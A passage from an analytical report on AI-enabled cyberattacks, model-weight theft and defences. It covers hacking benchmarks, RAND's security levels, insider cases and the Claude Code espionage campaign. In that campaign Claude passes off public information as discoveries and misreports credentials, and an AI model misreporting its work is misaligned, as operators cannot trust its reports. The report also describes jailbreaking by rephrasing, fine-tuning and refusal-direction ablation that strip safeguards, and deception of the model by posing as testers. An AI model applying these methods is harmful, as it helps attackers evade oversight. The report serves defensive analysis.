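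There is some evidence that full hardening can stop AI attackers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Yet the same model solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The most likely explanation is that the two testers mean different things by "hardened", and that Zero Energy, with its old patches and router mistake, was closer to the network of an ordinary company with good security than to the best possible defence. If so, the result suggests that such companies are vulnerable to this model.

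A model with a true success rate of 78% would still win all twelve runs about 5% of the time (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so the perfect score doesn't show that the attack always works. The larger uncertainty is that every run attacked the same network. Zorz notes that Zero Energy had no cloud identity provider and no real users. Another hundred successes there would be little evidence of how the models would do against a company that relies on cloud services, as most now do. With fewer systems and no users to deceive, the models had fewer ways in, but also less to search through.

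Some conditions made the test harder for the models than a real attack might be. The models had no human guidance, and the institute thinks a larger budget or better supporting software could improve their results. It describes its findings as a lower bound.

Zero Energy shows that a network can have many of the recommended controls, including separation and restricted administration, and still fall every time to a model with a foothold. It does not prove that best practice fails, because the network departed from best practice in several ways. The institute did not rerun the test with the router fixed or the patches up to date, so nobody can tell whether the attack would have failed without any one of the weaknesses.

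### ExploitGym: the same flaws with defences off and on

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison that the ranges lack. OpenAI was running this benchmark in July 2026 when its models broke into Hugging Face. It consists of 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. For each vulnerability, the agent gets a description and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to produce a working exploit, meaning an attack that retrieves a hidden value by running unauthorized code.

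With standard defences off, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. Wang and colleagues then reran the tasks each model had solved, this time with the defences on. One defence randomises where a program keeps things in memory, so an attacker cannot predict where to find them. Another confines the damage when part of the browser engine is corrupted.

| Model | Solved, defences off | Still solved, defences on | Reduction |
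|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | 94% |
| Four weaker models together | 38 | 0 | 100% |

The defences stopped the four weaker models completely, but the strongest, Claude Mythos Preview, still succeeded more than a quarter as often as it did without them. A team that had tested its defences only against the weaker models would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

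The reductions are probably somewhat too large. Each model had one attempt per task, and Wang and colleagues repeated only the successful attempts with the defences turned on. Some of those would have failed the second time by chance, even with the defences off. The defences also come from software makers, and most computers already have them. The results are therefore evidence about hardening in general, but an IT department can't get the same benefit again by switching these defences on.

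Updating a program would remove the benchmark flaw it contains, since all of these flaws are known. But agents often got in through a different flaw from the one they had been given. Claude Mythos Preview did so in 69 further tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90, usually because they noticed a more useful weakness nearby. Wang and colleagues did not count these as successes because they wanted to measure skill with a particular vulnerability, but a defender would count them. Fixing only the assigned flaw would not have kept these agents out, although updating the whole program might have closed several holes at once.

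Scores have risen since May. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis of OpenAI's published figures, reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 17% for Claude Mythos Preview in the original study. OpenAI may have used different time limits or settings, so the exact ratio means little, but the increase is clear. On a related benchmark, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but 39% when OpenAI rebuilt the test using vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The gap suggests that high scores on older flaws overstate what a model can do with new ones. Even so, a 39% success rate on recent flaws is a serious problem for companies that take six weeks to patch.

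### What the tests left out

The testers turned off **model-side safeguards** in the Zero Energy test and the main ExploitGym experiments to measure the models' full ability. For ordinary customers, these safeguards make a large difference. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, no attempt succeeded, and the filters blocked 88% of attempts before the model had used a single tool. That experiment used plain requests that weren't designed to get around the filters. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who keeps rephrasing can still find a request that gets through, unless OpenAI bans the account first.

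Safeguards are least effective against people who have a model's weights. The NCSC expects openly available models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, because they have been trailing the best closed models by four to six months. Results with the safeguards off may therefore be more relevant to a comparison that looks three years ahead.

For anyone choosing between defences, the tests' most important omission is **detection and response**. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated alarms or cut off the intruder. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and used 73 million tokens, so a team on watch would have had time to respond and activity to investigate. Irregular's short tests of evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, also give defenders some hope, because they suggest that models had been getting better at breaking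 in but not at hiding. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% on evasion and GPT-6 Astra 52%, while scores for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%.

Detection may help less against a real attacker. The models in Zero Energy had no security team to avoid, so they had little reason to work quietly, and a real attacker could instruct them to. Detection also helps only if somebody acts on it. If the fastest run had begun at 11 p.m., it would have finished before 4:30 a.m., when many companies have nobody at work who could disconnect a server.

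**A smaller exposed surface**, meaning fewer systems that anyone can reach from the internet, was not tested because the router mistake let the models skip the outer layer. Even an agent that can defeat almost any service has to reach it before attacking. Woods and Seymour ranked reducing the exposed surface first in their review of how well security controls work.

### Attacks in hours, patches in weeks

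The NCSC responded on the day of the results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which Peter Haigh tells all organisations that AI progress has changed their risks. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the agency considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or of its more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It does not take the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", and it thinks such attacks would probably be detectable.

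Its advice is familiar:

- disconnect whatever does not need the internet, and monitor the rest;
- replace or remove old systems that nobody can patch;
- use passkeys or multi-factor login, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

The agency acknowledges that none of these measures is new, but it now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". Verizon's 43-day median is about 67 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run.

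That ratio is striking but compares two different clocks. For patching, what counts is how soon after a flaw becomes public somebody has a working exploit for it:

days exposed = days to patch − days until an exploit exists

Suppose an exploit used to take 14 days to write. A slow firm that patches after 43 days was exposed for 29 days, and a careful firm that patches after 10 days was not exposed at all. If an AI agent writes the exploit in an hour, the slow firm's exposure rises by half, to about 43 days, and the careful firm's rises from zero to about 10 days. A firm that patches within 12 hours is exposed for at most 11 hours.

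An hour is plausible, since successful runs in ExploitGym took an average of 55 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview and 50 for GPT-5.5. Real cases will often take longer, because in those runs the defences were off and the agents began with an input that triggered the flaw. Faster patching still helps a great deal in this calculation, but it does nothing against a zero-day.

It is doubtful that organisations can patch that quickly. Most of the delay in Verizon's data came from the number of flaws to fix, and AI is increasing that number. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Defenders can use AI to keep up, but Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that they cannot yet use it as freely as attackers can (Martin,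 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). One difference is that mistakes can do defenders more harm. An attacker whose agent crashes a server loses a few dollars and can try again, while a hospital that installs an untested update overnight may lose its patient records system in the morning.

Attackers also have little reason to economise on runs. The median ransom payment in Verizon's data, $139,875, would pay for more than 800 runs at $168 each. The $168 doesn't cover the work of choosing victims, getting around safeguards and collecting the money. Even if that work cost a hundred times as much as the model, a gang could fail at seven companies for each one that paid and still cover its costs.

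## Model theft and insiders: threat analyses and known cases

Statistics about ordinary break-ins are a poor guide to model theft. A gang that extorts hospitals can move on when a target proves difficult, but only a handful of companies have the weights of a leading model, so someone who wants them is likely to keep trying the same companies, possibly for years and with a government's money. The evidence on model theft consists mainly of expert judgement about how it could happen, plus a few cases in which people got part of the way to stealing weights or took something else.

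### RAND's scale

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the source of most of the field's terms. It examines what it would take to protect a frontier model from different kinds of thieves, and focuses on weights because they are nearly all a thief needs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. To run a stolen copy of such a model, a thief needs only computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, which might be inferred from the weights. Running it costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

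RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, meaning ways of getting at the weights. A vector qualified if there was evidence that someone had used it in the real world, or if enough experts vouched for it. The experts then helped to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for five grades of attacker, assuming an average technology company as the victim. Each grade of attacker has a matching security level:

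| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | none specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | none specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

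A protective measure belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly use the attack method it blocks. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

### What each level requires

SL1 consists almost entirely of security basics, such as multi-factor login, least privilege, backups, access logs and reasonably frequent updates. RAND considers it enough to stop only the most trivial attackers.

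SL2 applies the same basics more strictly and without exceptions. Staff use hardware keys for sensitive actions, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and outsiders test the defences. The main danger at this level is an overlooked gap, such as a forgotten system that the login rules don't cover. A few measures are specific to AI, including training the model to withstand hostile inputs, but nearly everything else would be familiar to security staff at a well-run bank. SL2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

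At SL3 the work becomes expensive, but engineers know how to do it. Employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive access needs more than one person's approval. Guards sweep the premises for hidden devices. An elite outside team runs test attacks on the company, sometimes acting as an insider. Designers have to assume that the attacker already has a zero-day or a staff badge, so they need a second layer of defense that still works after the first fails. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, but others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable.

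SL4 changes the hardware and perhaps the data centre. One measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a thief needs

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. If the hardware allows only 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than 18 days, and somebody has a good chance of noticing. RAND's experts argued hotly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, and others thought they would fail to stop thieves while hampering legitimate use. SL4 also relies on confidential computing, which protects the weights even while the model is running. In mid-2024 RAND judged that technology promising but not ready for production, so SL4 was mostly expensive known engineering with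 some development still to do.

RAND called SL5 "currently not possible". It would require keeping the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, supervising everyone who goes near them, and using formal methods to verify key hardware. RAND left out measures that depend on novel research, but several of the measures it included did not yet exist, notably a device that would let a company sell access to a model without exposing its weights. Companies would probably also need help from national security agencies.

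The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, which would mean that money and discipline are enough to prevent theft. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation, in which case even an enormous security budget would leave the weights exposed to the most capable states.

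The scores are also more than two years old, and RAND warned that they could change. RAND defines each level by the attackers it stops, so the list of measures for a level has to grow as attackers improve. A criminal who could rent the ability that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in the Zero Energy test would be more dangerous than the criminals RAND's experts considered, and the measures listed for SL3 in 2024 may no longer stop such a criminal.

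### Sorting the 38 vectors

RAND groups its 38 vectors into nine categories but does not sort them by the kind of work needed to block them. A rough sorting puts each category where most of its defence seems to lie:

| Main defence | Categories, with number of vectors | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Security basics | Running unauthorised code (4), compromising credentials (4), bypassing the main security system (3) | 11 |
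| Costly but known measures | Undermining the access control system (4), physical access (7), supply chain (3), human intelligence (5) | 19 |
| Measures that still need research | Attacks specific to AI (5), hard-to-reach data and networks (3) | 8 |

Several placements are debatable. Two of the four vectors for running unauthorised code rely on zero-days, which patching can't stop, so they arguably don't belong in the first row. Vetting of staff and suppliers is a basic control, and treating it as sufficient would add the supply-chain and human-intelligence vectors to that row, for a total of 19. But vetting is not that strong, because someone can bribe or blackmail an employee years after the background check, and a supplier as trusted as SolarWinds would probably have passed. Depending on these placements, the basics are the main defence against 11 to 19 of the 38 vectors, or 29% to 50%.

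The share of thefts the basics would prevent could be lower or higher than that figure. A persistent thief needs only one open route, so a company that closes half the routes may gain very little. On the other hand, attackers prefer easy methods, and just eight of the 38 vectors appeared feasible for only the two state-level grades of attacker. (These are not the eight in the table's last row.) A company can ignore those eight for now if it is worried mainly about criminals, but not if it is worried about Chinese or Russian intelligence.

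### Guarding ideas

A rival who can't steal a model may still steal the knowledge of how to build one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's scale to the techniques and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is valuable because the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes for an annual gain of

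2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times.

A good idea is also hard to guard because, unlike weights, which fill a rack of drives, it may fit into one sentence and exist in code, chat messages and the heads of dozens of people. The RAND team counted 44 attack vectors, and its participants rated human ones, including careless talk at conferences, as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five security levels for protecting insights. The two lowest consist of "security hygiene" that most frontier developers may already practise. The third adds data classification, insider-threat programmes and stricter separation of networks. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. The main principle throughout is to give each person only part of the information, which slows ordinary work, including alignment research.

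Stolen weights are a greater near-term danger than stolen ideas because the thief can start using the model almost at once. Someone who stole only the ideas would still need data, many chips and months of training.

### Where the companies stand

Developers' safety frameworks describe their aims better than their actual defences. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's levels in its 2025 versions. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 is surprisingly low for weapons, since it does not cover insider threats.

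Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 standard with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The standard was designed to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers, but it did not cover "sophisticated insiders", roughly those with standing access to the systems that process weights. It therefore aims slightly lower than RAND's SL3. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's verdict on SL5 and gave that level as an example of something one company might be unable to achieve alone.

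Some recent changes at Anthropic indirectly address insider threats. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier agents and adding new controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. These controls may not stop an insider who means harm, but the monitoring might catch one.

Outsiders have had to guess which security level companies reach. The scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes a leading American developer with defences at about SL2, working towards SL3 and nowhere near SL4. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that developers "might" have the lower-level measures in place. These are informed opinions that nobody has checked by inspection. In October 2026, however, a startup provided something closer to a test.

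### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

Cathedral is an American cybersecurity startup founded by former members of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body. It ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Yildirim (2026) reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* that the agents took less than 12 hours to find a way to access meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They got in through flaws in business software made by other companies. Anthropic said that Cathedral had earlier spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success.

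Anthropic confirmed the breach but said that Cathedral's researchers reached only parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and no source code, customer conversations with Claude or model weights. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account based on reporting by The Washington Post, Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access that day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed the findings for the Post and concluded that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

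Basic security would probably have prevented the entry, either through stricter supplier checks or by giving the outside software less access to Anthropic's systems. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data also involved a third party. Better alignment of Claude would have made no difference, because people chose the target and the agents followed instructions. Model-side safeguards might have stopped the agents, but developers relax those safeguards for customers such as security companies testing willing clients.

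The case's implications for weight theft are less clear. The separation between business systems and weights apparently held, as SL2 and SL3 are supposed to ensure. But Cathedral had reasons to stop early, and a spy would have used the Slack messages and staff details to plan the next step. Both companies also had a commercial interest in their version of events. On the fairest reading, Anthropic had an ordinary gap in its outer defences, and nobody demonstrated a way from there to the weights.

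### The recorder at OpenAI

Thieves can steal secrets in person as well as over a network. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), an OpenAI engineer plugged a recorder wrapped in toilet paper into the back of a television in an executive conference room on about 28 September 2026. Staff found it two days later. The police arrested the engineer, a Saudi citizen, on 9 October. Prosecutors said he had no authority to use the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and strategy.

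The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations and will stand trial on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). He is not charged with espionage, and OpenAI has found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture, but they had not said what he might have wanted to do with recordings, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). His lawyers say the one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia that prosecutors cited against him were for a long-planned paternity leave. In November a judge released him on a $1 million bond. His lawyers said in a motion, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026) quotes from CNBC's report, that prosecutors had admitted finding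 no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over.

If the allegation is true, a simple control, such as a door that opened only for people entitled to use the room, would have prevented the recording. A sweep for devices, which RAND introduces at SL3, would have found the recorder, and OpenAI's staff did find it fairly quickly. The recorder could have captured strategy and research ideas but not weights. Even on the prosecution's account, the case is mainly evidence of how exposed a company's ideas are to its own employees, and it provides very little evidence about whether such a person could get into the systems that hold a model.

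### The Google engineer who took chip designs

The prosecution of Linwei Ding gives a fuller picture of a successful insider because it went to trial. Ding was a Google engineer who worked on the data centres where the company trains its models. For about a year from May 2022, he copied confidential files on Google's AI chips and supercomputer software to a personal account. Over the same period he secretly got involved with technology companies in China and secretly started one of his own. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

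Google had controls that should have made the theft difficult. Ding got around its checks on outgoing files by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDFs. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Least privilege would have helped only a little, since his job required access to much of what he took. Reviewing the logs more carefully might have stopped him after a month instead of a year. Security basics could therefore have limited the theft, but only if Google, one of the world's richest technology companies, had applied them better.

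Ding's method would not have worked for weights. He took documents, which are small and look like ordinary office work. Two terabytes of weights are too much to paste into a notes application, and a company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a much better chance of noticing a transfer of that size.

### Leaks, but no known theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no one is publicly known to have broken into a leading developer and stolen the weights of a frontier model. However, RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the best of its time. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a version of one of its models.

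Both models leaked from people outside the company who had received a copy legitimately. The companies could have prevented the leaks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving outsiders access there, as most leading closed developers do. Stronger passwords at Meta or Mistral would not have helped, nor would safer behaviour by the models. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, though the models were far weaker than current ones.

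The absence of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most hacking operations run by states and similar groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of the most serious ones they knew of had never become public. Companies can also keep breaches quiet. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied discussions of its technology, but the public learned of it only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024.

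### How much danger a stolen model adds

Stealing a frontier model increases the risk of catastrophe only to the extent that it lets the thief do things they couldn't do otherwise, and anyone can already download a model that is almost as good. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap is wider in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

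An invented timeline shows what that means over three years. A developer finishes a dangerous model, a gang steals it immediately, and the gang needs one month to get it running. The developer releases the model to customers in month 3. An open-weight model catches up six and a half months later, in the middle of month 10. The gang has had the ability to itself, outside the developer's control, for

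9.5 − 1 = 8.5 months.

For the remaining 26.5 months of the three years, everyone has access to an equivalent open-weight model. If the danger per month were the same in both periods, the theft would account for 8.5 / 35, or about 24%, of the total danger. But thousands of groups can download an open-weight model. If wide availability is ten times as dangerous per month as one gang having the model, the theft's share falls to about 3%. On these assumptions, spending heavily to guard a model whose equivalent will soon be free looks like a poor way to prevent catastrophe.

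The most important reply is that the calculation assumes somebody will publish an equally dangerous open-weight model on schedule. Developers or governments may stop such releases once models become dangerous enough, for example in designing pathogens. The gang would then have a unique ability for all 35 months, and the theft would account for all of the added risk from uncontrolled copies. In that case, theft prevention would matter most for the most dangerous models, which an average across benchmarks can't show.

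Another reply is that a few months can be a long time in this field. The Zero Energy results showed that a six-month lag can separate an attack that always fails from one that always works. Defenders need those months to use the new model to find and patch flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Raschka's three-month gap also concerns publicly sold models. Developers have stronger ones in-house, so a thief who takes an unreleased model gets a longer lead.

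The risk also depends on who steals the model. A criminal group or a small state would gain more from a theft than China would, because Chinese companies already make the leading open-weight models. China would gain some months in the AI race and perhaps useful technical details. That may be a serious problem for American policy, but it does not by itself make an event that kills dozens of people within three years much more likely.

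### Imitation from outputs

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, the rival sends a model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. RAND includes this among its five AI-specific vectors. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It is unknown how much of the quality of Moonshot's Kimi models comes from Claude's answers, because Moonshot also has capable researchers and other sources of data.

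Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the rival uses the same service as every paying customer. The main defences are identity checks, usage limits, and software that detects suspicious patterns of questions so that the developer can ban the accounts. These defences resemble model-side safeguards more than security basics or alignment work. They are imperfect because a developer has to sell answers to make money.

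Theft is more worrying than distillation partly because a thief gets every ability the model has, while an imitator learns only from the answers it receives. If classifiers block detailed help with hacking or pathogens, those answers never enter the imitator's training data. This may partly explain why open-weight models lag further behind in hacking than in general, although differences in training would also explain it.

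Attackers can also try to reconstruct a model's weights from its responses, which is called model extraction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Recovering a whole frontier model is much harder, and nobody has publicly shown that it can be done.

### Why alignment does little against a thief

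Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it however they like, and removing its refusals takes much less work than creating them did. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for under 20 cents. They did this through OpenAI's customer fine-tuning service, without access to the weights.

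Someone with the weights can skip the retraining. At each step of its work, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Arditi and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests in 13 open-weight models. The difference gave them a direction, r, which largely determined whether a model refused. They then removed that component from every activation x:

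x′ = x − (x · r) r,

where r has length one. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests, and their other abilities changed little. Newer models may need more elaborate treatment, but a thief has unlimited attempts and no account to lose.

Deeper alignment, which shapes what a model is trying to do, has the same weakness. A thief wants a model that reliably does what its user asks, which is close to what developers want. The thief can apply the published methods with different goals. Better alignment techniques might even help the thief, who also wants an agent that doesn't cheat on its tasks.

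Removing dangerous knowledge before training works better than teaching a model to withhold it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than models with ordinary safeguards did. But a thief who has the missing texts can still put them into the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model that can write and repair software well already knows most of what it needs to attack software.

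When insiders don't take the weights, whether the model's training helps protect against them depends on their access. An engineer who can retrain the model is in nearly the same position as a thief, and the only safeguards are approval rules, logs and colleagues. A contractor who can only type requests cannot change the model, so its training still offers some protection. If the model refuses to help plan an attack, or to hide instructions in its successor's training data, the contractor has to get past both the model and the company's controls.

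## Deliberate misuse: attacks by people using AI

People who want to attack someone with AI rarely need to steal a model, because they can open an account with a developer or download an open-weight model. Enough of these attacks have happened since late 2025 to apply the but-for test to real cases. The victim's security basics, the developer's model-side safeguards, or alignment work could have stopped each one. Security basics do much more than the other two against computer attacks, but almost nothing against biological weapons.

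### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins.

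The attackers built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the software split the attack into small technical tasks for several copies of Claude. These copies mapped the network, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the important steps, such as using stolen credentials or copying data out. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes on review.

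Basic security measures would probably have stopped or contained several of the intrusions. This is an inference from the attackers' methods, because Anthropic doesn't describe each victim's defences. The attackers relied on ordinary open-source tools and very little custom malware. Claude took credentials from configuration files and tried them on one system after another, which works only where passwords are left exposed and give more access than they need to. Most of the 30 targets kept the attackers out, partly because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries.

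**Model-side safeguards** failed at first and then ended the campaign. The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them, with thousands of requests at peak times and several operations per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts, and later improved its classifiers. By then some victims had already lost data.

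**Alignment work** would have made little difference. Training the model to follow its user's wishes more closely would have made it more useful to the attackers. A model more faithful to its developer's wishes would have refused if it had understood what was happening, but the attackers had hidden that from it. Better judgement about suspicious requests might have helped a little, but a hired tester and a spy can issue identical commands, and even a very cautious human contractor might not be able to tell them apart.

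Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. Its report contains no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could check against their own logs, and it recommends Claude as a tool for defenders. Such bans are routine, though. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

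### A marked rise since September 2026

A year later, attackers no longer had to build such software themselves, because security testers had published free programs that let a language model plan and run an intrusion. Criminals and spies adopted these programs, which government agencies call agentic offensive frameworks. The best known, ARTEX, came out in July 2026.

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They worked faster, searched more thoroughly and spent less than people working without AI, but the agency found that they exploited no new weaknesses. It concluded that best practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had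 seen.

That is the strongest statement in favour of the basics from anyone with access to current cases, but the NCSC sees only attacks that somebody noticed. It describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect, so quieter attacks may be missing from its sample. "Best practice" is also a demanding standard. An agent can find a forgotten key or an unprotected interface within minutes, so an organisation has to apply the basics almost everywhere, and the breach records show that few do.

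The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, came to the same view on 1 December. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA says agentic offensive frameworks change only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques used or the vulnerabilities targeted. It mostly recommends the security basics. According to *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026), a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

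### The FBI's warning

On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using such tools since at least October against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world. It named no victims and gave no count. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) adds that people still chose the targets and oversaw the runs in the campaigns documented so far, so these are cases of misuse rather than agents acting against their instructions.

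CrowdStrike, a security company, linked ARTEX to a China-based group that targeted more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them, or fewer than 5%. Microsoft described a Chinese state-aligned group whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. That group also exploited a compromise of ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and took over the identities that ConnectWise's applications used to access customers' systems. In several attacks, it gained privileged cloud access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

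The ConnectWise attack would have been harder to stop with security basics than the others. A customer could have patched everything and required a second factor from all its staff, and the attackers would still have come in through a trusted supplier's application. Least privilege would have limited what that application could reach, and a response would also have helped if it had been very quick. In *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (2026), Constantin reports that the bureau wants organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected systems automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards. The bureau also says that these attacks typically chain several small misconfigurations together until they reach administrator control. Fixing one of those misconfigurations may stop the attack, but an agent that tries many routes may find another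 chain.

### Japan's breach reports

Japan has better data than Britain or the United States because it requires companies to report leaks of personal data to a regulator within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Of the 2,094, 830 came in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily rate rose from about 10 to about 52.

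This fivefold rise is not a reliable measure of AI's effect, because the regulator counts reports from companies, not attacks. One break-in at a cloud provider with 200 business customers can produce 200 reports. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) describes a private survey that found a sharp rise in breaches through services such as email distribution platforms, which suggests that this happens often. AI's role is also uncertain, since *Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of people using AI tools.

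If attackers got in mainly through suppliers, vetting suppliers and limiting how much customer data each one holds would have prevented more of these leaks than patching by the companies that reported the leaks. Nobody has published which models the attackers used, so it's impossible to say how much the models' safeguards could have helped. The leaks may be costly, but none is known to have killed anyone.

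### The race to patch PHP

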